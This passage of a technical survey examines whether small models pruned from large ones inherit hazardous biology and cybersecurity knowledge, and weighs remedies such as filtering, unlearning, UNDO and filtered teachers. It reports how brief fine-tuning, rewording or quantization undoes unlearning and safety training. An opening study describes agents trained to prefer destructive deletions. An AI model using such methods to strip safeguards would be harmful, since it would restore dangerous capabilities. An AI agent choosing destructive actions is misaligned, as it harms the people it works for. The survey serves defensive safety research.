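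Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) ran the closest test with a pruned model in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to prefer deleting things, then trained students on records of it doing harmless tasks. A student from the same 8B model chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, up from 1.2%. They also paired the 8B model with Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made by pruning the 8B model, and the rate rose by 13 to 15 percentage points whichever model was the teacher. But the three 8B students ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, so the comparison is rough, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the shared weights. All these experiments test preferences and behaviour, not facts, so they are weak evidence about hazardous knowledge.

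### Teacher correction

A parent can be a poor teacher on text unlike its training data. Sreenivas and colleagues suspect that differences in token frequency are the cause. To correct for this, they trained the parent further on about 100 billion tokens of the retraining dataset, with a peak learning rate one-fifth of the original. This step, which they call teacher correction, improved the student but barely changed the parent's scores. For example, Mistral NeMo 12B went from 69.0% to 70.1% on MMLU and from 65.1% to 62.3% on ARC-Challenge.

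If the dataset were filtered, correction would also act as late filtering for the parent. It might make the parent less likely to produce hazardous terms, which would give the student cleaner targets. Training on a similar amount of new text removed most of OLMo-7B's advantage on leaked questions, but correction might remove less because of its low learning rate. The steady MMLU score doesn't show how much correction would remove, since the correction data presumably covered many of the same subjects.

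With filtered data, correcting the parent before pruning it looks safer than pruning the original parent and correcting the teacher while the student trains. If the parent is corrected first, some hazardous knowledge might already have faded from the student's starting weights. Otherwise, the student would start from the original weights and, early in retraining, learn from a teacher trained on hardly any filtered text. Sreenivas and colleagues got similar results with both orders, so correcting the parent first should bring no obvious loss of quality.

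Even then, correction might hide knowledge in the parent without removing it, and pruning would copy the weights that still held it. A low WMDP score for a corrected parent would therefore be better evidence about the answers the student learns from than about the weights it inherits.

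## Knowledge that tests miss and brief retraining restores

A student retrained on filtered text might score at chance on WMDP and still have some of its parent's hazardous knowledge in its weights. A researcher can test for this by training the student on the filtered-out subject and checking whether it learns faster than a model never trained on that subject. In small experiments with unpruned models, two students with almost identical outputs learned at very different speeds. But learning speed also depends on factors unrelated to knowledge, which weakens it as evidence.

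### What a low score leaves open

A low score shows only that a model failed particular questions asked in a particular way. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods on WMDP and a new biology dataset. Rewording the questions or adding five solved examples to the prompt could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Training the models on unrelated data restored almost all of their original performance.

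Later work varied the text used for this extra training. *BLUR* (2025) found that even loosely related text that doesn't contain the answers can restore some of the knowledge. One of its test sets for WMDP is ordinary college biology. In the experiments in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with sentence structure similar to the removed material's restored more than text on the same subject. A filter for hazardous subjects would miss text that is similar only in structure.

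This matters for pruned students because they are usually trained further after the developer tests them. The developer may train them to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems, and users of an open-weight model can train it on anything they like. However, all these results come from unlearned models. Unlearning deliberately trains a model not to give certain answers, and a little further training may undo that. Knowledge that faded because the retraining text never mentioned it might be harder to restore.

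O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models, which never had the hazardous knowledge, on Wikipedia articles, and the models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The same training quickly undid the protection in unfiltered models that had been through circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text. So if a pruned student's WMDP score rises after training on text with no hazardous biology in it, the student probably had hidden knowledge, though a score that stays low doesn't rule it out.

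### The relearning test

A relearning test trains the student on the removed subject and records how its score rises. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with such tests, because without one, nobody can tell from the number of steps a model takes to recover whether the knowledge was hidden or gone.

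A filtered control can provide the baseline. If t_student and t_control are the numbers of training steps the two models need to reach the same score, then

saving = 1 − t_student / t_control.

Latent knowledge is knowledge that ordinary questions don't reveal but that a model can relearn faster than it could learn it from scratch. The idea comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

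In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) measured such a saving in speech recognition models with 109 million parameters. They trained models on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French, much as a developer might switch from unfiltered to filtered text. Within 4,000 updates on French, the models' accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9%. This was close to the 25.4% they scored when the researchers shuffled the audio, so the models had in effect stopped understanding spoken German.

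When retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models previously trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models trained on English and then French. The second comparison is more useful because both groups had switched languages, but only one had been trained on German before. Most of the reduction in steps therefore came from the earlier German training.

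The saving was still modest, and it may depend on how speech models work. The advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the models' earliest layers with those of French-only models. Those layers process basic features of sound that French also needs, so training on French would tend to preserve them. Specific facts about viruses might not be preserved in the same way in a language model.

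A student can also beat its control just by being better at learning. Rosati and colleagues trained versions of BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to tell two kinds of news article apart. A version with ordinary pretraining but no earlier training on this task learned it in about 75 steps, while a randomly initialized version hadn't learned it after 1,000. This is another reason to match the control to the student in general ability as well as size.

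### Two students with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues' experiment on Korean is the clearest demonstration of latent knowledge in starting weights. They repeated it with arithmetic, which makes the result more convincing.

In both experiments, a filtered model was the teacher for two student models. One student started from random weights, and the other started from the weights of a model that had both a wanted and an unwanted skill.

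| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of every model | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Wanted skill | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Unwanted skill | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Training of the model with both skills | About 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | About 100 million tokens, mixed with English text |
| Relearning | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |

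The arithmetic problems were bare equations and short word problems. They used whole numbers up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division. Before the experiment, the model with both skills solved about 87% of each kind of problem. For the filtered teacher, the researchers replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text.

The students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the whole mixture, including the Korean text and the multiplication problems. The distillation loss fell towards zero for both. In the language version, the student that started from the bilingual weights predicted Korean about as badly as a model never trained on Korean. An ordinary test would have shown no important difference between it and the freshly initialized student.

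The researchers then trained both students and the teacher on the unwanted skill. For both arithmetic and Korean, the student that started from the unfiltered weights learned much faster than the other two models. The models finished in the same order at all ten learning rates the researchers tried.

In the language version, retraining on 8 million tokens, under 1% of the Korean that the bilingual model had originally seen, restored much of its Korean ability. This happened even though the model had matched a filtered teacher almost perfectly before retraining.

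### How close this comes to a pruned student

A pruned student differs from these students in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

The experiment probably exaggerates what a pruned student would inherit, because it involved no pruning and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's data. The lack of pruning might matter a great deal, since Lee and colleagues found that damaging the weights with noise before distillation slowed relearning.

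This experiment was also a harder test of whether knowledge survives than filtered retraining would be. The students saw Korean text throughout and learned to give the same answers as a model that didn't understand it. A student retrained on filtered text rarely sees hazardous documents, so nothing directly trains it to get them wrong. The language student also trained on roughly as much text as the bilingual model had, while NVIDIA retrained its pruned Llama on less than 1% as much text as its parent. If Korean ability survived that much contrary training, hazardous knowledge that survives pruning could plausibly survive retraining on text that seldom touches it.

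The hardest difference to judge is that Korean and multiplication are skills, while knowing that a certain mutation has a certain effect is more like knowing a single entry in a list. A model that once knew Korean may keep general abilities, such as grouping characters into words, that make all Korean easier to learn. Similarly, the student might relearn virology quickly because it still has general knowledge of biology, which any useful model would have, and not because it has kept the hazardous details.

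Lee and colleagues didn't test a student that started from equally well-trained weights without Korean, so part of the head start could come from longer training. Longer training can't explain all of it, because the English-only teacher was also a trained model and learned slowly. The speech experiment dealt with this problem better.

### Removing the neurons that respond to a concept

Pruning may not remove latent knowledge even when it deletes the neurons that hold it. An early experiment with a similar method had discouraging results, although they show less than the paper's title suggests. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small models to pick out names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and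 retrained the models on the same task.

The F1 score measures performance by combining the share of names found with the share of answers that are right, and equals 1 when both are perfect. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The concept had moved, mostly to earlier layers, and the neurons that now represented it tended to have responded to similar words before.

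If calibration on filtered text led a developer to delete the neurons most responsive to virology, neighbouring neurons that respond to ordinary biology might be able to take over their function. But the retraining data in this experiment was full of place names, so the models could relearn the concept from the text. A pruned student retrained on filtered text would have much less opportunity to relearn virology.

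Lo and colleagues also had no comparison model that had never learned the task. They had trained the original models on it for only three passes, so recovery in two passes is not clearly faster than learning it the first time. Their results show that a network can recover from a large, targeted cut, but not how much of the recovery came from knowledge left in the weights.

### Long training on the removed subject

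To tell whether a model is relearning hazardous biology unusually fast, a researcher needs to know how slowly a model learns it with no prior knowledge. The Deep Ignorance models provide the best evidence. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on two passes through 24,453 scientific documents about the removed subject, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did this four times per model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added weights.

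The filtered models resisted this training better than unfiltered models with circuit breaking, even when the circuit breaking included extra training against attempts to undo it. The researchers report that earlier safeguards applied after pretraining typically failed within several hundred training steps. One would expect this if those safeguards left the knowledge in place and filtering kept it out.

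O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect collecting good text to be the larger obstacle. They also note that their tests set only a lower limit on what a determined person could recover. Their collection of text was tiny compared with what the strong filter had removed, so the filtered models had little chance to catch up with the unfiltered one.

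Rosati and colleagues dispute the assumption that the speed of relearning reflects what a model contains. We rely on that assumption when we infer that a pruned student inherited knowledge because it started at the same score as a filtered control and then pulled far ahead during the same training.

### Equivalent models that learn at different speeds

The same network can be written with different weights. Take a model that multiplies its input by u and then by v. With u = v = 1 it gives exactly the same outputs as with u = 4 and v = 1/4, because only the product matters. But training doesn't adjust the product directly. It adjusts u in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u, so a small step changes the product by about

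η e (u² + v²),

where η is the learning rate and e is the error signal. The bracket equals 2 for the first version and about 16 for the second. The second version therefore learns eight times as fast at first, even though no test of its answers could tell them apart.

Large language models can also be rewritten in this way. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly, without changing either model's outputs. They then trained each on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested it on another 100. The table gives averages over three runs, with the median number of steps to reach 60% on the training questions.

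| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, the faster form of the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model. The slower form of the unfiltered model fell behind the filtered model on the held-out questions and took longer to reach 60%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance comes from the form in which its weights happen to be written, and that filtering itself may offer little or no resistance.

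I.e., a guarantee of slow relearning has to hold for the fastest equivalent form:

guaranteed steps ≤ min over forms g of t(g),

where t(g) is the number of steps that form g needs. This part of the argument seems right, since someone who has the weights can choose the form. The researchers also construct a toy model that contains no information about the task's labels and yet learns the task in one step, because one of its inputs already equals the answer.

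The experiment is weaker support for the claim that the filtered model has no real disadvantage. On held-out questions, the sped-up filtered model closed only about 59% of the gap with the unfiltered model. The remaining difference of six questions out of 100 could be due to chance or to a real difference in knowledge. More importantly, the researchers compared the sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model in its original form. By their own principle, the fair comparison is between the fastest form of each, and they didn't report a faster form of the unfiltered model.

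Training on benchmark questions for 293 steps is also a different test from training on scientific text for 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues used the full set of WMDP biology questions, so the filtered model could have improved substantially by learning the shortcuts that the corrected subsets are meant to exclude. At the end of the paper, they describe their result more modestly, as a limit on what removing information can guarantee rather than a judgment on whether filtering is useful.

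### Testing facts left out of the training

The dispute weakens relearning speed as evidence for or against inheritance. A pruned student might learn faster than its control because pruning and retraining happened to leave its weights in a convenient form. This is a particular worry with width pruning, which Xu and colleagues found badly disturbed the scale of signals between layers. A student that learns slowly could still have plenty of latent knowledge in an inconvenient form. In another of Rosati and colleagues' experiments, a BERT-Tiny model took 280 steps to relearn a task they had tried to remove, but only 25 when they rewrote the same model.

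Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates, which deals with part of the problem because rescaling a whole group of weights can have the same effect as changing the learning rate, but it doesn't deal with differences between groups. Some unlearning methods, such as the one in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), optimize directly for slow relearning, which makes a good result on a test of relearning speed harder to interpret.

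Deeb and Roger have a better test for this purpose. They divide the removed facts into two groups that give no clues about each other, train the model on one group, and test it on the other. For instance, learning the years of other events doesn't help a model work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the model starts answering questions about the second group correctly, the training can't have taught it the answers, so they must have been in its weights already.

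Researchers applied several unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then trained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, test accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same training. Those accuracies include correct guesses. If the original had scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 52.8%, or about 79% of the original's margin above chance. That is still strong evidence that the methods had hidden most of the knowledge.

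The objection about equivalent forms doesn't undermine a positive result on this test, because rewriting a model can make it learn faster but can't supply a fact that neither the weights nor the training contains. A negative result is less informative, because the form of the weights might have kept the training from bringing the facts out. The test also needs independent questions. Deeb and Roger found that the original WMDP wasn't suitable because some of its questions use the same information, so they made a reduced version.

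No published study appears to have run this test on a pruned student and a matching control. With the Deep Ignorance models, a researcher could prune the unfiltered and the strongly filtered model in the same way and retrain both on the same filtered text. The researcher could then train both students on one set of hazardous-biology questions and test them on a separate set. Because the parents are so alike, the students should be similar in general ability and weight scale. If the student from the unfiltered parent improved much more on the held-out facts, the most likely explanation would be that its weights had retained the knowledge through pruning and retraining.

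## Ways to stop the inheritance and what they cost

The surest way to keep hazardous knowledge out of a pruned model is to keep it out of the parent, which also preserves all the compute that pruning saves. If the parent has already been trained on unfiltered data, the best-supported remedy is to start the student from random weights, which gives up most of that saving. Several other remedies reuse the parent's weights and need less compute, but the evidence for them is weaker and comes mostly from unpruned models.

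### Filtering the parent once

If a developer filters the parent's training text well, the parent's weights hold little hazardous knowledge for a student to inherit. The developer can then prune any number of students from the parent and use it as their teacher without its outputs passing on much hazardous knowledge. The developer also has to apply the same filter to the retraining text, but the 40-fold token saving still applies to each student.

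This only works if the developer filters before training the parent. Suppose NVIDIA had already trained its 15.6-billion-parameter parent on unfiltered text and wanted one clean model of 8 billion parameters. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so retraining the parent on filtered text would take about twice as much compute as training the small model from scratch on the same text, even before pruning. Retraining would make sense only if the developer also wanted a clean parent or a family of students.

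Filtering the parent's training text also removes the knowledge from the parent. A company might want its largest model to help vetted virologists through a monitored service, and publish the weights of only the small one. Filtering would make both models worse at virology. A developer who prunes someone else's model can't filter the text it was trained on.

### Training against the subject

A filtered model can still learn the subject from documents the filter missed, or from text a user trains it on later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make this harder by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. With medicine as a harmless stand-in, they trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters from random weights on educational web text. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones, which made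 up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. In its simplest form, this step is

θ_new = θ + c η ∇ℓ_med(θ),

where ℓ_med is the loss on medical text, η is the ordinary learning rate, and c makes the step larger. They set c to 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

They then trained the finished models on biomedical papers from PubMed. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed to predict new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents. RMU, which the researchers applied to the filtered model, is an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal response to unwanted text in a random direction.

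| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required over 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. It added only about 2% to the number of training steps and barely affected performance on general text. It harmed performance on biology somewhat more than filtering did.

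These are still small amounts of text. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and anyone able to train the model at all could train it on that many. The filtered model needed only 0.10 million, perhaps the length of 10 to 20 papers. That is too little text to teach medicine, so part of what the models relearned was probably the style of biomedical writing. When Glarou and Jaggi continued training to about 16 million tokens, the largest DETER model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions, but no worse than the one with token filtering.

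It is unclear whether a pruned student would inherit the extra resistance. The benefit of filtering should survive pruning, because the parent never learned the filtered material and so can't pass it on. But the suppression steps may work by arranging the weights so that the model learns medicine slowly, and pruning and retraining could rearrange them. A bad score can also be misleading. In one of the researchers' experiments, the ordinary and suppression steps shared the optimizer's running averages of past updates. The finished model looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of training on PubMed.

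### Unlearning the parent and giving the student a fresh start

A developer who already has an unfiltered parent can train it to unlearn the hazardous subject, then use it to teach a randomly initialized student. Lee and colleagues call this unlearn-and-distill and tested it on models trained on both English and Korean, or on all four arithmetic operations.

One of their three unlearning methods, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on unwanted text, while preserving its performance on wanted text. After 100 steps, the bilingual model's loss had risen from 3.47 to 12.38 on Korean, but only from 4.94 to 4.99 on English. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45, so the model had in effect stopped predicting Korean. A user could easily undo this by training the model on Korean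 again.

The researchers then trained a student of the same size to match the unlearned model's probabilities on the original mixture of text, including the Korean. They didn't have to filter out the Korean because the unlearned model's predictions on it were only guesses, so matching them didn't teach the student the language. The student's starting weights didn't encode any Korean either.

These students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Their resistance to relearning depended on the teacher. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU solved 62% of addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, while the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt solved 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning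 than the MaxEnt teacher's student.

The main advantage over filtering is that the developer needs far fewer labels. Unlearning used examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify every document. For hazardous biology, though, the teacher would have to fail on the subject in whatever form it appeared. Korean is easy to recognise from its script, but a virology finding can appear in a news story or a patent, and if the teacher still predicts it correctly there, the student can learn it.

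A fresh start requires a full training run, since the students took as many steps as the original models. For a model like Minitron 8B, that would give up the 40-fold saving. Less training may be enough, since in Xu and colleagues' experiments a fresh model needed five times as many tokens to overtake a width-pruned student. But their parent model was only lightly trained. The student of Meta's much better-trained Llama kept its lead for far longer, so a fresh start gives up more when the parent is better.

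### UNDO: damaging the weights before distillation

Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise between keeping the parent's weights and discarding them. In UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, a developer unlearns the subject in the parent, damages a copy of the unlearned model, and trains the copy to match the undamaged version. The damage follows the formula

new weights = (1 − a) × old weights + a × b × noise,

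where the noise has the size of an ordinary random initialization, a is between 0 and 1, and b scales the noise. The researchers usually set b to 0.1. For a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of −0.3, the formula gives:

| a | Share of the old weight kept | Calculation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−0.3) | 0.394 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.3) | 0.182 |
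| 1 | 0% | 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 × (−0.3) | −0.030 |

With a = 1, nothing of the old weight remains. If b is also 1, the result is an ordinary fresh initialization, and UNDO becomes unlearn-and-distill. The researchers found that b mattered much less than a, and that shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. Weight decay also shrinks weights, but far more slowly. At the rate in the earlier example, it would take about 92,000 steps to reduce a weight to 40% of its value.

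To compare settings, Lee and colleagues measured how far UNDO closed the gap between unlearning alone and filtering:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is the model's performance on the unwanted skill after relearning. A value of 0 means UNDO added nothing to unlearning, and a value of 1 means it was as good as filtering. They tested values of a up to 0.8 and trained each damaged model until it recovered 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted skill, or had gone through the pretraining data once.

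Raising a increased both robustness and the compute required. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with a, and even a = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, robustness did not improve meaningfully until a reached about 0.55. At a = 0.6, recovery took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. The strongest setting was as robust as filtering and used 60 to 80% of the compute of full retraining.

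That is less than full retraining but much more than pruning. The table applies these shares to the 3.8 trillion tokens NVIDIA used to train Nemotron-3 8B from scratch. The two UNDO rows are extrapolated from models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, so they are only a rough guide.

| Way of making an 8-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Compared with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Prune and retrain (Minitron 8B) | 94 billion | 1 |
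| UNDO, a = 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.3 trillion | 8 to 14 times |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 2.3 to 3.0 trillion | 24 to 32 times |
| Fresh start (Nemotron-3 8B) | 3.8 trillion | 40 times |

The researchers also applied UNDO to hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They made the model unlearn biology or cybersecurity, shrank the weights with a = 0.25 and no noise, and distilled. In every combination they tried, the model then relearned WMDP material more slowly than after unlearning alone. But its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88 points, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability.

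Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion Gemma was originally trained on, and they didn't have Google's data. The loss grew with a, which sets the amount of damage. The MMLU score was 55% before the procedure, 49% with a = 0.25, 37% with a = 0.35, and 25%, no better than guessing, with a = 0.6.

The explanation is plausible, since the smaller models had needed over 1,000 times as large a share of their data to recover from a = 0.6. The researchers didn't test it, and a proper test would be expensive. If Gemma needed the same 20 to 35% of its data, recovery would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, several times NVIDIA's token budget for retraining a model four times the size.

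Pruning followed by distillation is a little like UNDO, since both damage a model and then repair it by training it to match a teacher. But pruning deletes the least important parts and leaves the rest intact, while UNDO weakens all the weights. A developer could combine them by unlearning the parent, pruning it, shrinking the remaining weights, and distilling from the unlearned parent. The student would need more retraining than an ordinary pruned model, but perhaps less than a model trained from scratch. No published test of this combination seems to exist.

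### Pruning the hazardous parts deliberately

A developer who is already pruning the parent could try to delete the weights that hold hazardous knowledge, but this is difficult because facts don't seem to be stored in separate weights. The attempt would add very little compute, since scoring the weights takes only a small sample of text, and the developer would still save just as many training tokens.

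Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, developed a method for pruning weights that support one behaviour but matter little to others. For each weight W, they estimated how much the loss L on examples of the behaviour would rise if they set that weight to zero:

rise in loss ≈ −W × ∂L/∂W.

In one experiment, researchers listed the weights with the largest estimated rise, excluded from the list those that also mattered for a set of ordinary tasks, and deleted the rest. This worked well against the tendency to write harmful answers, which depended on about one weight in 100,000.

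The method did not isolate factual knowledge. As a control, the researchers applied it to the weights most responsible for answering 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models tested, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, trivia accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The researchers conclude that factual knowledge shares its weights with many of the model's other abilities.

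This is a reason for pessimism, but the experiment targeted all factual recall, and one subject might be easier to separate than everything a model knows. The researchers also measured the damage to only one other ability, and a developer worried about misuse wouldn't mind losing it. The result applies to hazardous biology only if useful abilities would suffer in the same way.

Pruning attention heads is somewhat more promising for memorized text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that removing heads that mattered little for ordinary text reduced word-for-word memorization in GPT-2-XL and Pythia. Removing random heads sometimes reduced it more, but cut GPT-2-XL's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 61% to 20%. As with distillation, though, a model that can't reproduce a paper's text may still be able to state its findings.

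Deliberate pruning may leave knowledge in a model even when it appears to have removed it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that pruning tends to lower correct answers in a model's ranking without erasing them. For example, an intact model dated the discovery of the Azores to "around 1427". After pruning, it answered "the 15th century", which the researchers counted as wrong although 1427 is in that century. The first token of the original answer still ranked third, and the model still picked the right date from a list. A developer who pruned the virology weights and then asked open questions could easily overestimate how much knowledge the pruning had removed.

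### Unlearning the parent and then compressing it

Unlearning the subject once in the parent and then pruning the parent as usual would take the least compute of the ways to use unlearning. Each student would keep the full saving in training tokens. This works only if the unlearning survives both pruning and retraining.

Most of the evidence on compression is about quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A common 4-bit format rounds every weight to one of 16 values, scaled to fit each group of weights. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) unlearned WMDP subjects in two models of about 8 billion parameters and tested them before and after rounding. The table shows some of their results, including the two largest recoveries.

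| Model and subject | Unlearning method | Original | After unlearning | After 4-bit rounding | Share of the drop that returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, biology | Gradient ascent | 76.3% | 26.0% | 31.0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1, biology | NPO | 76.3% | 44.3% | 42.3% | None |
| Llama 3.1, biology | MANSU | 76.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | None |
| Qwen3, cybersecurity | SimNPO | 53.7% | 27.0% | 40.3% | 50% |
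| Qwen3, cybersecurity | GU+SimNPO | 53.7% | 33.3% | 44.3% | 54% |

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the hazardous text. NPO and SimNPO train the model to avoid hazardous answers, and GU limits the effect on other text. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that forgotten knowledge returns under compression, but in most of their tests the recovery was small or absent. The two Qwen results are more worrying because compression reversed about half of the drop in hazardous knowledge.

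They attribute the recovery to how small the changes are. Unlearning spreads its updates over billions of weights, and they estimate that each weight can move by only about 0.000002 before other abilities get worse. The smallest gap between rounded values is about 0.0008, or 380 times as large, so they argue that rounding erases the change. This can't be the whole explanation, because the original scores did not fully return. A change of 1/380 of a gap should push roughly one weight in 380 over a rounding boundary, and each of those weights then moves by a whole gap. Rounding therefore preserves the average change but adds a lot of error.

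MANSU, the researchers' own method, searches for the layers that contribute most to the hazardous answers, changes only the weights in those layers that matter little to other text, and makes each change large enough to cross a rounding boundary. On Llama, it removed about two-thirds of the above-chance score on biology and lowered MMLU by only three points. With randomly chosen layers, the biology score fell less and MMLU fell by 13 points. The choice of layers therefore matters, which is a reason to be less pessimistic about separating facts. But these scores come from multiple-choice questions and don't show how quickly the model would relearn the subject.

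Pruning probably poses less of a rounding problem, because methods such as Wanda and Minitron's width pruning mostly copy the surviving weights exactly, including any small changes from unlearning. The greater danger is the student's later training on tens of billions of tokens. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that much briefer training on harmless text can undo unlearning, especially if the text's sentence structure resembles that of the removed material. A retraining set of broad web text will contain nearly every sentence structure.

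*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the networks it examined, the supposedly erased knowledge remained detectable in the weights, and further training tended to restore its original encoding, even on unrelated data. The work has not yet shown whether this holds for large language models.

If the developer applies unlearning to the parent, prunes it, and then retrains the pruned model to match the original parent, the retraining could directly undo the unlearning. Using the unlearned parent as the teacher would at least train the pruned model toward the unlearned behavior.

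Unlearning methods are improving, and a durable enough one would be the most attractive remedy for an existing parent. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attempt to restore the knowledge through further training. Unlearning done before the loss on other text had risen by 0.1% mostly lasted, but later unlearning was usually reversible. These results favor stopping early and accepting a smaller drop in the WMDP score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduced relearning further by adding a method that targets minor components of a model's internal representations. Neither result shows that the unlearning would survive a retraining run as long as NVIDIA's.

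### Using a filtered model as the teacher

A developer could also leave the parent unchanged and retrain the student with a different teacher that never learned the subject. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary, unpruned students. They used on-policy distillation, in which the students generated responses to a set of prompts and the researchers trained the students' probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. This method corrects what the students would actually write, including mistakes that the teacher would never make.

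Their main experiments tested behaviour. The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten harmful web text before pretraining, and the student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests before and after training it on harmless mathematics problems.

| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
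|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student with ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student distilled on the teacher's responses | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student distilled on its own responses | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Distilling the student on its own responses made its safety much more durable than ordinary safety training did, though less durable than the teacher's. The method also helped two larger Llama students.

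A further test used a filtered Deep Ignorance model as the teacher and Zephyr-7B, which had ordinary pretraining, as the student. This comes close to replacing an unfiltered parent with a filtered teacher during retraining. After distillation, Zephyr scored 31.3% on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, and training on mathematics raised this only to 32.0%. A copy treated with RMU instead of distillation rose from 28.1% to 36.3% after the same training, and the filtered teacher rose from 24.6% to 25.2%. On general tests, the distilled student averaged 51.4%, between the teacher's 42.2% and the RMU model's 56.9%.

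If a suitable filtered model already existed, this remedy would add little to the number of tokens needed to retrain a pruned student, and the teacher can be smaller than the student. Its stability under mathematics training is also encouraging, but the test didn't include relearning on hazardous text, which is harder to withstand. Lee and colleagues' bilingual student matched a filtered teacher almost perfectly and still relearned Korean quickly.

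The behavioural experiments showed the same risk. When Shang and colleagues replaced 10% of the mathematics problems with harmful examples, the distilled student complied with 51.0% of harmful requests, compared with 57.4% for the student with ordinary safety training. At 20%, the two were about equally unsafe, while SafeLM complied with only 23.2%. The filtered teacher had changed the student's behaviour, but the student's weights still came from ordinary pretraining, and a fairly small amount of harmful text brought out the unsafe behaviour learned there.

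## What is known about the parents of released small models

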